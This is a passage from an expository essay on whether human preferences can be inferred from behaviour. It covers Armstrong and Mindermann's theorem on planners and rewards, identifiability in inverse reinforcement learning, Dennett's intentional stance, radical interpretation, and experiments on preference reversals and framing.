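Stuart Armstrong, who was at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute when he and Mindermann wrote their paper, accepts that people do this, but says they don't start from behaviour alone. Humans have evolved a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and mistakes to others, which works in much the same way in everyone. Two people who watch the tenant will therefore reach similar conclusions about her, and so will the tenant herself. People also use this ability to predict each other, so it isn't surprising that their predictions often come true.

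On this account, the tenant's agreement with the friend is good evidence that they share assumptions, but it doesn't show that either of them derived those assumptions from what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. This follows from the theorem, provided that people's judgements single out some pairs over others. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the assumptions are inborn. Parents constantly tell children that somebody is cross or didn't mean it, and a child may need to inherit only a little to learn the rest from them.

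Some of the disagreement is about emphasis. Armstrong says nobody can infer the tenant's wants without assuming that she usually acts on them. A critic replies that she obviously does, and both of them use the assumption. Armstrong concedes that the critic has the better point when people judge other people. He thinks his result matters more for powerful AI systems, which may not share the human assumptions and could change the world so much that those assumptions stop working.

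### An alien who gets people wrong

Armstrong illustrates the danger in the LessWrong post *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*. An alien studying humans notices that they say different things in public and in private, and when emotional and when calm. Her own species is sincere when speaking publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too.

The alien finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and go out of their way to serve them. She concludes that the praise is sincere, because it matches what people do, and that the mockery is perhaps a way of bonding with friends.

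Her mistake would be hard to correct. If people explain it to her calmly and in private, she will discount what they say for that reason. If they make an emotional public declaration, it will look odd, and other people will be contradicting it. She may conclude that emotional public declarations of calm private opinions are insincere too. Armstrong points out that she would be right about this, so in this case learning something true makes her overall theory harder to correct.

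One commenter proposed finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements match it. This is a good way to learn when people lie about facts, but it is less useful for learning what they want, because the alien would have nothing independent to check the statements against. Another commenter suggested trading with the aliens or watching how they spend their energy. Armstrong replied that an observer who took human choices at face value would conclude that people don't want to be rich, since they pass up so many chances to make money. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to distinguish not noticing a chance from not caring about it, which requires further assumptions.

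The story doesn't prove that such an alien would stay wrong. Several readers thought the alien was too sure of herself, and a less confident one might keep considering both theories. Armstrong isn't sure the problem is unsolvable. He distinguishes a strong claim, that even an observer with infinite time could not learn an alien theory of mind, from a weaker one, that a clever observer with plenty of data could not do it in a reasonable time. The theorem supports the strong claim only for an observer who has no suitable assumptions. How many assumptions an observer needs in practice is still an open question.

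### Why the theorem and the computability argument can both be true

According to the computability argument, some program can reason about preferences as well as people do. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because a simulation of the friend's brain would include the friend's assumptions. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to find such a program by having a learning algorithm look for the simplest explanation of recorded behaviour.

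A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people know what they want, so a perfect simulation of a brain must contain that information. Armstrong replied that someone would still have to interpret the simulation, as with the scan of the tenant, but that labelling its parts, such as a pleasure centre, would make this easier.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob is playing as though he has them. She calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a program, a reader could check the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" really represents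 his behaviour. The parts of a brain have no such names, so somebody has to decide what to call them.

### Can a program learn the assumptions from words and labels?

Language models train on a great deal of writing about what people wanted and what they regret. The theorem applies to these statements too, because making a statement is a kind of behaviour. A tenant who says "I wanted the fish" could in principle always report the opposite of what she wants. A program has to assume that some statements are sincere before it can use any of them as evidence of what people want.

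The assumption needed may be small. Learning to predict what the friend would say about the tenant's wants is an ordinary prediction task, and the program's predictions can be checked against the friend's actual answers. The program doesn't need to split the friend into a planner and a reward function. Its users need to assume only that the friend's judgements are worth trusting. This is probably the most practical way round the theorem, because the program can learn human assumptions without anyone writing them down.

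Gorman and Armstrong also treat normative assumptions as labels on data. One example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are rules for settling conflicts, such as ranking moral values above matters of taste. They think a complete list would take far too long to write by hand.

Labels reflect the judgement of the people who provide them. A programmer who collects examples of clickbait to train a detector is deciding which articles people click on but don't really want to read. Most people would agree about most of the examples, so this usually does no harm. Relying on the labeller's judgement is riskier where people disagree, or where the situation is so new that nobody's judgement is reliable.

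Labellers can also be careless. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options without giving them full attention. It writes the log-odds that a person picks A over B as β(v_A − v_B) + η, where v is how good each option really is by her lights, β is how much attention she pays and η is her default leaning. Suppose she picks A about 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Several explanations fit:

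| Attention (β) | True difference (v_A − v_B) | Default leaning towards A (η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the last row, B is better by her own standards, and she picks A mostly out of habit, perhaps because A is longer. The paper proves that for any values of v, some set of defaults makes them fit the data. A larger model or more labels of the same kind would not help. If we assume she has no default leaning, A must be better, but we still can't tell by how much.

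### Are biases a sensible use of limited effort?

Thinking takes time and energy, so it can be sensible to use shortcuts that sometimes go wrong. Resource-rational models treat many apparent biases as the best a person can do with limited computation. This offers a reply to the theorem, because if people's planners make good use of limited resources, observers can dismiss the anti-rational planner, which uses them to find the worst option.

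Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in theory this could explain many biases and show observers which planners to expect, but that it seems extremely difficult in practice. They add that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This second objection applies mainly to models that explain biases by the environment in which humans evolved. A model that starts from the person's own goals avoids this problem but still relies on the normative, if reasonable, assumption that she uses her effort well in pursuing them.

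It is also hard to observe how much effort searching takes her. If the tenant takes the first flat she sees, she may not care much about flats, or she may care a lot but find viewings exhausting. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much to find out before they choose. It shows how an analyst can recover features of their utility if the analyst partly knows what they believed beforehand and those beliefs were correct. We can learn more about the tenant's tastes from her choice if we know what she expected the other flats to be like.

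### What narrows the set of rewards

Even an observer who knows the planner may not be able to recover the reward function. Suppose someone gets 5 extra points whenever she enters a park and loses 5 whenever she leaves. Ignoring any preference for earlier rewards, the points cancel out over each visit, so she has no reason to change her route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that expert behaviour alone identifies the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind.

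Such adjustments can matter when the world changes. Suppose bus 5 goes to the park, and a program has credited the extra points to taking bus 5. If the bus company changes the route, the program will still predict that she will take bus 5 for the points. Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can make different predictions in a new environment, although some predictions are the same under all of them.

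One remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction readers by Lee and colleagues. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero, which let them work out how much readers valued each episode. That assumption is easy to accept here, but Rawat and Rust stress that it is not always harmless. If it is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Another remedy is to observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments, which determines her rewards up to a constant if she plans the way the model assumes.

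Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for people who choose badly, provided we know a limit on how badly. In a simple version of their method, the rewards for fish and pasta add up to 1, and the tenant orders fish on 80% of evenings when she is tired. If we know that she loses at most 0.1 on average through her mistakes, pasta can't be better than fish by more than 0.125, since 80% of 0.125 is 0.1. Fish can't be better than pasta by more than 0.5, since 20% of 0.5 is 0.1. When she is rested, she orders fish on 95% of evenings and loses at most 0.05 on average, so pasta can't be better by more than about 0.053.

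Each new set of choices can rule out more reward functions, and under some conditions the method works even if nobody in the data chooses nearly perfectly. But we need information other than the choices to set the limits on the mistakes. If we allowed the tenant to lose as much as 1 on average, her orders would rule out no reward functions, and if we set the limit too low, we might rule out the true one.

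The way a person makes mistakes also affects how much an observer can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In general, her behaviour reveals only her favourite action in each situation, because she need not show how she ranks the others. An observer can learn more if the person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she chooses better options more often, with odds that depend on how much better they are. The paper acknowledges that this is not a realistic model of human limits, since she would need to know the exact value of every option to choose this way.

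Some mistakes about a person's preferences persist however long an observer watches her. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models a person who tries different options but plays down bad news and clings to her first expectations. With some probability, she will keep choosing a worse option forever, and an observer who only watches will take it for her favourite. The paper finds that an observer who intervenes can identify biases of this kind. For example, a waiter who brings the tenant a plate of pasta she didn't order might learn something he couldn't learn from years of her restaurant bills.

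All these methods assume that the tenant has a reward function and try to find it. Her preferences for flat A over B, B over C and C over A fit the planner-and-reward model in several ways. An observer can give her any of the three rankings that keep two of these preferences, and attribute the third to an error in her planner. Or, if the reward for a flat can depend on which other flat is on offer, the observer can say that she made no mistake.

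## Whether a concept without a precise definition can be true or useful

A concept can be precise but useless. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) defined his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point has an exact location, but nobody needs to know it. The concept of "lunch" is useful without an exact definition, since people who agree to meet for lunch usually do meet.

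The concept of preference is useful without a precise definition, just as the concept of lunch is. It is harder to say whether claims about preferences can be true. If a friend says that a tenant wants a quiet flat, something has to make that claim true or false. Philosophers have looked for it in the tenant's head, in the pattern of her behaviour, and in how observers interpret that behaviour.

### States in the head

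In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that preferences are as real as electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists see the trail it leaves in a cloud chamber, and their best theory of such trails includes electrons. Similarly, the best explanation of why a man leaves his office for a café may be that he wants coffee and believes the café has some. Dietrich and List think we should accept the existence of whatever our best theories refer to, unless we have an independent reason to doubt those theories.

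They argue against behaviourism, the view that talk of preferences only redescribes what people do. They think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a claim with its content. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, the tenant's lease is evidence of what she wants, but it is not the want itself.

This doesn't mean that a scanner could find the want in her brain. According to Dennett, though, the philosopher Jerry Fodor took beliefs and desires to be structures in the brain, written in an internal "language of thought". If Fodor was right, a good enough scanner could settle how the tenant ranks the flats, although it might find three separate preferences that form a loop. Dietrich and List, less specifically, treat preferences as real features of the mind and doubt that economists could replace them with descriptions of brain processes.

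They also distinguish underdetermined questions, which the evidence doesn't settle, from indeterminate ones, where there is no fact to settle. New kinds of evidence may help with the first kind but not the second. The theorem on planners and rewards shows that behaviour underdetermines what people want. It doesn't show whether there is a fact about what they want.

### Patterns in behaviour

Dennett's answer starts with prediction. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Anyone can predict this way that the tenant will duck if someone throws a brick at her, although nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles.

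Dennett set out this approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which he wanted to settle whether something is an intentional system "pragmatically", without asking whether it really has beliefs. In 1991 he went further and argued that successful predictions depend on a real pattern.

Dennett illustrated this with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture has five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots have the wrong colour, the sender can list them at about 10 bits each, which adds about 90 bits. Even if a random quarter of the dots are wrong, an ideal code needs about 730 bits on average, plus the rule. If half of them are wrong, the rule no longer saves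 anything. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

By this standard, the tenant really wants quiet if "she wants quiet" shortens the description of what she does. The claim can be true even though it has exceptions and no exact boundary. "She wants to live beside an airport" would be false, because nearly everything she does would be an exception and the claim would not shorten the description.

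A pattern can be real even if it adds nothing to the world beyond the parts that make it up. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if three are, and is off otherwise. This rule perfectly predicts everything on the grid. Someone could in principle build a chess computer out of these cells, and an observer who recognised the chess could guess the next move in her head. If she used only the rule, she would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

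The intentional stance may apply too widely, since a thermostat also behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of wants is legitimate only when it unifies events that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test because its behaviour already has a simple mechanical description. The tenant passes because "she wants quiet" explains why she buys earplugs, leaves a party early and pays more for a room at the back, although these actions involve quite different movements.

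Dennett also considers a sceptical reply, which he attributes to the philosopher Richard Rorty, that talk of wants may seem to work only because the people who use it encourage each other. Dennett points out that astrologers encourage each other too, but people have got rich only by selling horoscopes, never by betting on them. Someone who used talk of wants to bet on whether people duck would do very well. This is a good answer for claims about wants that lead to different bets.

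Dennett thinks the pattern can be less sharp than our words for it. In another of his pictures, the dots form blurred bands. A program repeatedly picks a small window and gives all the dots in it the majority colour, until the bands have crisp edges. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland think language does something similar. A definite sentence such as "I prefer A" may therefore report a state that isn't definite.

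### Interpretations that the facts leave open

Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson approached the problem through translation. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language must work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time. If the tenant calls a flat beside a motorway "quiet", she may have a false belief about the flat, or she may mean something else by "quiet".

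Davidson took decision theory as a model because wants and beliefs are hard to separate in the same way. Suppose the tenant will give up 4 units of utility for a chance at a prize. She may think she has a 50% chance of a prize worth 8 to her, or an 80% chance of one worth 5. Both have an expected value of 4, so this choice alone can't show which she believes. If the interpreter also learns what she would give up to win the same prize on the toss of a coin she considers fair, he can work out what the prize is worth to her, and then how likely she thought she was to win it in the first case. But this method requires her choices to be consistent, and her choices between flats are inconsistent.

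In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is to attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have in his place. Another is to attribute beliefs and desires that make his behaviour rational.

Such principles may still allow several interpretations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's and Davidson's views imply that there can never be a single correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Timothy McCarthy finds that Davidson's and Lewis's constraints allow many incompatible interpretations of even a simple language, but he claims that a modest set of further principles can remove the indeterminacy for an idealised speaker.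 The tenant is not an idealised speaker, and someone who doubts that there is a fact about what she wants may also doubt that there is a fact about which principles to add.

Davidson did not find the indeterminacy alarming. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. If each predicts her behavior correctly 90 times in 100 but they make their mistakes on different occasions, they disagree 20 times, and each is right on 10 of those.

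Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that both interpretations could be equally good overall, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true account of her mind. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for example if its defenders need increasingly far-fetched excuses.

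One could object that the last moments before Ella's death would reveal what she intended. Dennett accepts that they would favour Brown, but says that an observer who looks at such details has switched from interpreting her wants to describing her body. His reply is convincing only if her brain contains nothing that corresponds to the want. If Fodor was right about the brain, there was a fact about her intention, and both men lacked access to it.

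### A stance taken in order to help

Armstrong's position in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* resembles Dennett's, except that Armstrong's observer attributes wants to people in order to satisfy them rather than to predict what people will do.

The difference matters to a program that has to order dinner for the tenant. The program can't use Dennett's betting test to find out whether she likes what she usually orders, because the rational and anti-rational explanations of her orders lead to the same bets.

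People rarely notice the problem because they rely on their evolved theory of mind, which Armstrong calls an "empathy machine". When people applied it to the weather, they came up with gods. "Thor is angry" sounds simpler to a human than electromagnetism, but it is much harder to explain to someone who doesn't already know what anger is. Armstrong believes that an AI without this machinery could predict people perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

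A user called Veedrac disagreed in the comments. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. A utility function only puts numbers on preferences. A thermometer could give hotter things lower numbers, but this choice has no bearing on whether heat is real. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can partly define through empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac asked whether an observer who fully understood the mind, including what experiences feel like, would still find no specific set of preferences.

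Veedrac has the stronger argument about agony. The anti-rational explanation does more than reverse the numbers on a scale, because it implies that the tenant dislikes the meals she orders, and that is true or false however hard it is for an outsider to tell. The theorem shows that her behaviour isn't enough to establish what she wants. Armstrong would need another argument to show that there is no definite fact about what she wants. But most preferences don't come with such a strong feeling. The tenant may feel nothing that puts flat A above flat B, and in such cases Armstrong's view is more plausible.

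Another commenter on Armstrong's work went further and said that humans are clusters of atoms that have preferences only once an observer describes them in less detail. On this view, the preferences exist in the observer's model, so an AI that models a person has no hidden "actual preferences" to check its model against. It can only try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong answered that this was one reason he spoke of constructing a person's utility function rather than learning it.

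The argument from atoms would also apply to temperature, which appears only when we ignore the paths of individual molecules, yet a thermometer can still be wrong. The commenter also needs people to have some wants that don't depend on the AI's model. If people want to be modelled in a certain way, the AI can get that wrong. If this want existed only in the AI's model, the AI could justify any model by including in it a want to be modelled that way. He could reply that people can look at the model and object. That would be a useful check, but the AI would then be relying on a fact about people.

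### Could people have no preferences at all?

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people who want to align AI with human values can't consistently deny that humans have any. If humans don't really have values, they don't really value alignment either, so nobody can be seriously trying to achieve it. People who deny that humans have values would have to find some other problem that makes sense.

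This argument shows that the most extreme form of scepticism about values gives nobody a reason to build an AI differently. It doesn't prove that anyone has values, since it's possible that nobody does and alignment researchers are confused. It also doesn't work against milder forms of scepticism. The tenant can want help finding a home without having a definite ranking of the four flats, just as a wood can be real without having an exact edge. Taylor then adopts the working assumption that the brain contains something like one or more maximisers of expected utility. That assumption needs separate support.

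People's ability to recognise their own errors is better evidence that a claim about what they want can be wrong. In the LessWrong thread about utility functions, Vladimir relied on this ability when he distinguished the correct answer to a question about preferences from the answer a person actually gives. An example from Dennett seems to count against Vladimir's view. Two people predict everything a machine does, but they disagree about which program it is running and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

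Unlike this machine, the tenant can comment on her own choices. If she signs for A and then says she misread the rent, an interpreter who insists that she wanted the higher rent has to explain away her remark, her annoyance and her call to the agency. Needing such far-fetched excuses counts against an interpretation. But she takes back none of the preferences in her cycle, so an interpreter can't tell from her remarks which one is the error.

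### Skill without a definition

Shah's examples in the Future of Life Institute podcast, a child catching a ball and a neural network recognising images, show that a learner can become skilled without definitions. But in both examples there is a way to check whether the learner has succeeded. The ball ends up in the child's hands or on the ground. The pictures came with labels, and if two people disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a wolf or a dog, someone may be able to go and look at the animal.

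Preferences don't always allow such a check. Taylor argues that a trainer can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but values are states of mind, so the trainer has no independent record to compare with the robot's answers. One of her readers replied that people can tell a great deal about each other's values, and asked how else children learn them.

They are both partly right. If the friend predicts that the tenant will order fish, her order checks the prediction as well as dropping a ball checks a prediction about how it falls. If the friend says that the tenant would enjoy the fish, her face when she eats it is weaker evidence but still quite good. If the friend says that the tenant really prefers flat A to flat C, there may be no comparable evidence, because she can live in only one at a time and might be content in either.

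Shlegeris raised a related objection right after Shah's ball example. Even if a neural network predicts a person very well, a programmer can't necessarily extract some other fact from it by imposing a particular structure on it. If the network has to model Shlegeris as a planner and a utility function, its predictions may still be excellent, but the utility function may be nothing like one he would want anyone to maximise.

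Shah agreed and connected this to the is-ought problem in philosophy. Facts about what people do or say, or about their brains, don't by themselves imply what anyone ought to do for them. A helper also needs a bridging assumption, such as that it is good when a particular neuron fires, or that people ought to get what they say they ought to get. Shah thought some such assumptions might be reasonable enough to build into an AI. The child with the ball doesn't need a bridging assumption, because nobody doubts that she is trying to catch it.

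### Can anyone put a person's preferences into a machine?

In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that nobody can put a person's preferences into a machine so that it acts as that person would have preferred. He thinks there are no such preferences to copy, so his argument doesn't depend on the difficulty of reading minds.

Vinding first argues that a brain can hold far too little information to describe every being on the planet whose welfare matters, so nobody can have precise preferences about what should happen to each of them. The future contains many more situations, including moral dilemmas that nobody has thought of. He thinks our preferences about states of consciousness that we can't yet conceive of are about as undefined as our ancestors' preferences about colonising space were ten million years ago.

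People also change their minds when they learn something new. After encountering a modest number of new arguments, Vinding gave up classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, for a view that gives priority to suffering. Even a nearly perfect scan of his earlier brain might not have been enough to predict this change. He also asks how confidently anyone could use a scan of your brain today to predict what you will choose for dinner in twenty years, from dishes made with ingredients nobody has invented yet.

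The argument about information is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can cover a huge number of cases. The rules of addition, for example, let people add numbers they have never seen before. Preferences can work the same way. Suppose we describe flats by 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether they have a balcony. That gives about 1.1 quadrillion possible flats, and storing an arbitrary ranking of them would take nearly seven million gigabytes. But if a tenant gives each feature a weight and scores each flat by adding the weights of the features it has, 50 numbers are enough to rank them all.

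Vinding could reply that people's actual rules are rough, conflict with each other, and leave out features nobody has thought of. This is true of the tenant, who has no weight for a flat that reports on her health. It also seems true of the preferences that interested Vladimir. He wanted correct answers even to questions that nobody could ask or understand, and there may be nothing in a person's head that determines those answers.

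The best reply is that when the new dishes arrive, the machine can tell her what they are and ask which one she wants, so it doesn't have to work out all her preferences in advance. Similarly, a good assistant who has worked for someone for twenty years doesn't rely on notes from the first week. Vinding's argument is strong against a machine that copies a person's preferences once and acts on the copy forever, but much weaker against one that keeps consulting the person. He accepts that people can build rough rules into machines, and consulting the person could be one of those rules.

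But asking has limits. Some decisions can't wait for an answer, and others can't be undone if she later changes her mind. Asking also works only if her answer depends more on her than on how the machine words the question. A human assistant has the same difficulties, so Vinding's argument doesn't show that machines must do worse than people.

### When the vagueness matters

In a postscript to his paper, Lewis suggested that if several interpretations fit Karl equally well, we could attribute to him only what they all agree on. This gives a useful test of whether an imprecise preference can guide a decision.

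There are 21 ways to turn the tenant's judgements about her four flats into a complete ranking. These rankings disagree about A, B and C, so a letting agent who recommends A has chosen a ranking for her. Suppose a fifth flat, E, is more expensive, noisier and darker than the other four. If the tenant cares only about rent, quiet and light, every sensible ranking puts E last. The agent can then truthfully say that the tenant would prefer any of the other flats to E, even though her preferences are still incomplete and contain a loop.

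According to Dietrich and List, the scale of a utility function also matters little when an economist explains one person's choices, but it becomes a problem if someone uses the numbers to compare people's well-being. Suppose two flatmates both want the only quiet bedroom. On one pair of scales, the room is worth 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so a program that maximises the total gives it to the first. If we double all of the second flatmate's numbers, his predicted choices stay the same, but the room is now worth 0.8 to him, so the program gives it to him instead.

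## What experiments show about the stability of people's preferences

The example of the tenant whose preferences form a loop is invented, so it shows only that such preferences are possible. Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested how consistently real people rank things. Some of their experiments suggest that people construct their preferences while answering a question, partly based on how it is asked. Other experiments, including some that use nearly the same bets as the first group, suggest that most people choose quite consistently.

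### Two bets, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets such as this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet would pay $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. The students picked the bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

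Someone who values a safe bet more than a long shot should choose the safe bet and also ask a higher price to sell it. But 73% of the students in one experiment asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it.

On average, they priced safe bets 7 cents below their average payout and long shots $3.56 above it. A student who picked the safe bet in this pair and priced both bets in line with those averages would give these answers:

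| Task | Safe bet | Long shot | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Picked | Rejected | Safe bet |
| Pricing | $3.88 | $7.50 | Long shot |

No utility function gives both rankings. The student can also be used as a money pump. If he pays $7.50 for the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet and sells that for $3.88, he ends up where he started but $3.62 poorer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and then not lowering it enough to account for the odds. When people choose, they can compare the bets directly, and the odds matter more. In a second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prizes affected only the students' prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

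In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The experimenter explained the pricing rules at length, reminded the students of their earlier answers and asked for a final decision. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. When the experimenter pointed this out, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything and said their answers reflected how they felt.

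The result has held up well. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, even on bets that lose money on average. The economists Grether and Plott designed experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). They expected better incentives and stricter controls to remove the effect, but it persisted. Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they decided, which made reversals less common but did not eliminate them (*Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*).

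### When random error looks like incoherence

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize. One man never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. At prizes in between, he accepted some of the time, and more often as the prize grew.

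This kind of wavering can make people's preferences look circular. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) imagine 100 people who value a safe bet and a long shot equally but are less sure about the long shot. When offered a choice between a bet and a sum of money slightly larger than the bet is worth to them, they take the long shot 27% of the time and the safe bet 7% of the time. When offered the two bets, they choose at random, with equal probability.

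The chance that one of them picks the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite loop is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%. The experimenter would see roughly 13 loops in one direction and 3 in the other, and might conclude that people's preferences really are circular.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had already checked whether error alone could explain their results. Each of the 14 students in the real-money experiment answered about six pairs, which gives 84 combinations of a choice and a pricing:

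| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the safe bet | 21 | 27 |
| Picked the long shot | 4 | 32 |

Suppose a student has one true ranking of each pair but sometimes slips, perhaps more often when pricing than when choosing. Let p be the probability that the true ranking puts the safe bet first. Whatever the two error rates are, the table then implies that

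p(1 − p) = (21 × 32 − 27 × 4) / (84 × (21 + 32 − 27 − 4)) ≈ 0.31

But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. No value of p fits, so slips of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Fourteen students are a small sample, but the two larger experiments also gave impossible values.

Loomes and Pogrebna separated error from the effect of the question more directly. They offered 184 people a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. To measure how much each person valued each bet, they had them choose between the bet and various sums of money, repeating each choice four times. They also asked for the value directly, using a slider that started at zero, and avoided any mention of buying or selling. Finally, each person chose between the two bets eight times.

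| | Values inferred from repeated choices | Values set directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the safe bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average value of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People who mostly picked the safe bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
| People who mostly picked the long shot but valued the safe bet more | 1 | 1 |

When people set values on the bets directly, most of them reversed, valuing one bet more highly but choosing the other. Of the 184 people, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still picked the safe bet all eight times. Reversals nearly disappeared when the values were derived from the same people's choices.

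People were consistent within each method. Those who put a high direct value on one long shot also tended to put a high direct value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But the correlation between the two methods' values for the same long shot was only 0.17.

These results show that people's answers depend a great deal on the question, but they can't by themselves show that no preference lies behind the answers. Someone who picks the safe bet eight times out of eight may well prefer it and be bad at pricing gambles. Or she may have one habit for choosing and another for pricing, with no underlying preference behind either. Loomes and Pogrebna don't claim to know which method reveals people's true preferences.

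People also seem to be less consistent when a decision is close. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found in *Preference Reversals* that people take longer over choices they later contradict, and explained reversals by a mixture of imprecise preferences and overpricing. Some of the imprecision may be ambivalence rather than carelessness. *Beyond Noise*, a December 2025 working paper by Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, again found that people gave different answers to the same choice, and neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. Their answers varied more when the bets' most noticeable features favored opposite choices.

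### The same options in different words

Describing the same options differently can also change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These are the same two options, but only 22% took the certain one.

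Each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently given the other wording.

Another of their problems shows that people can fail to act on a firm preference. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Of the 150, 73% made both choices and only 3% made neither.

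| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Popular pair | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Unpopular pair | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. People clearly prefer more money to less, but 73% of the first group did not add up the outcomes.

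The disease problem has been one of the more reliable findings in psychology. In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested it and twelve other effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*), and it was one of the ten that replicated consistently. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, gives the effect as 0.60 standard deviations, which corresponds to a gap of very roughly 30 percentage points between the wordings, compared with 50 in the original study.

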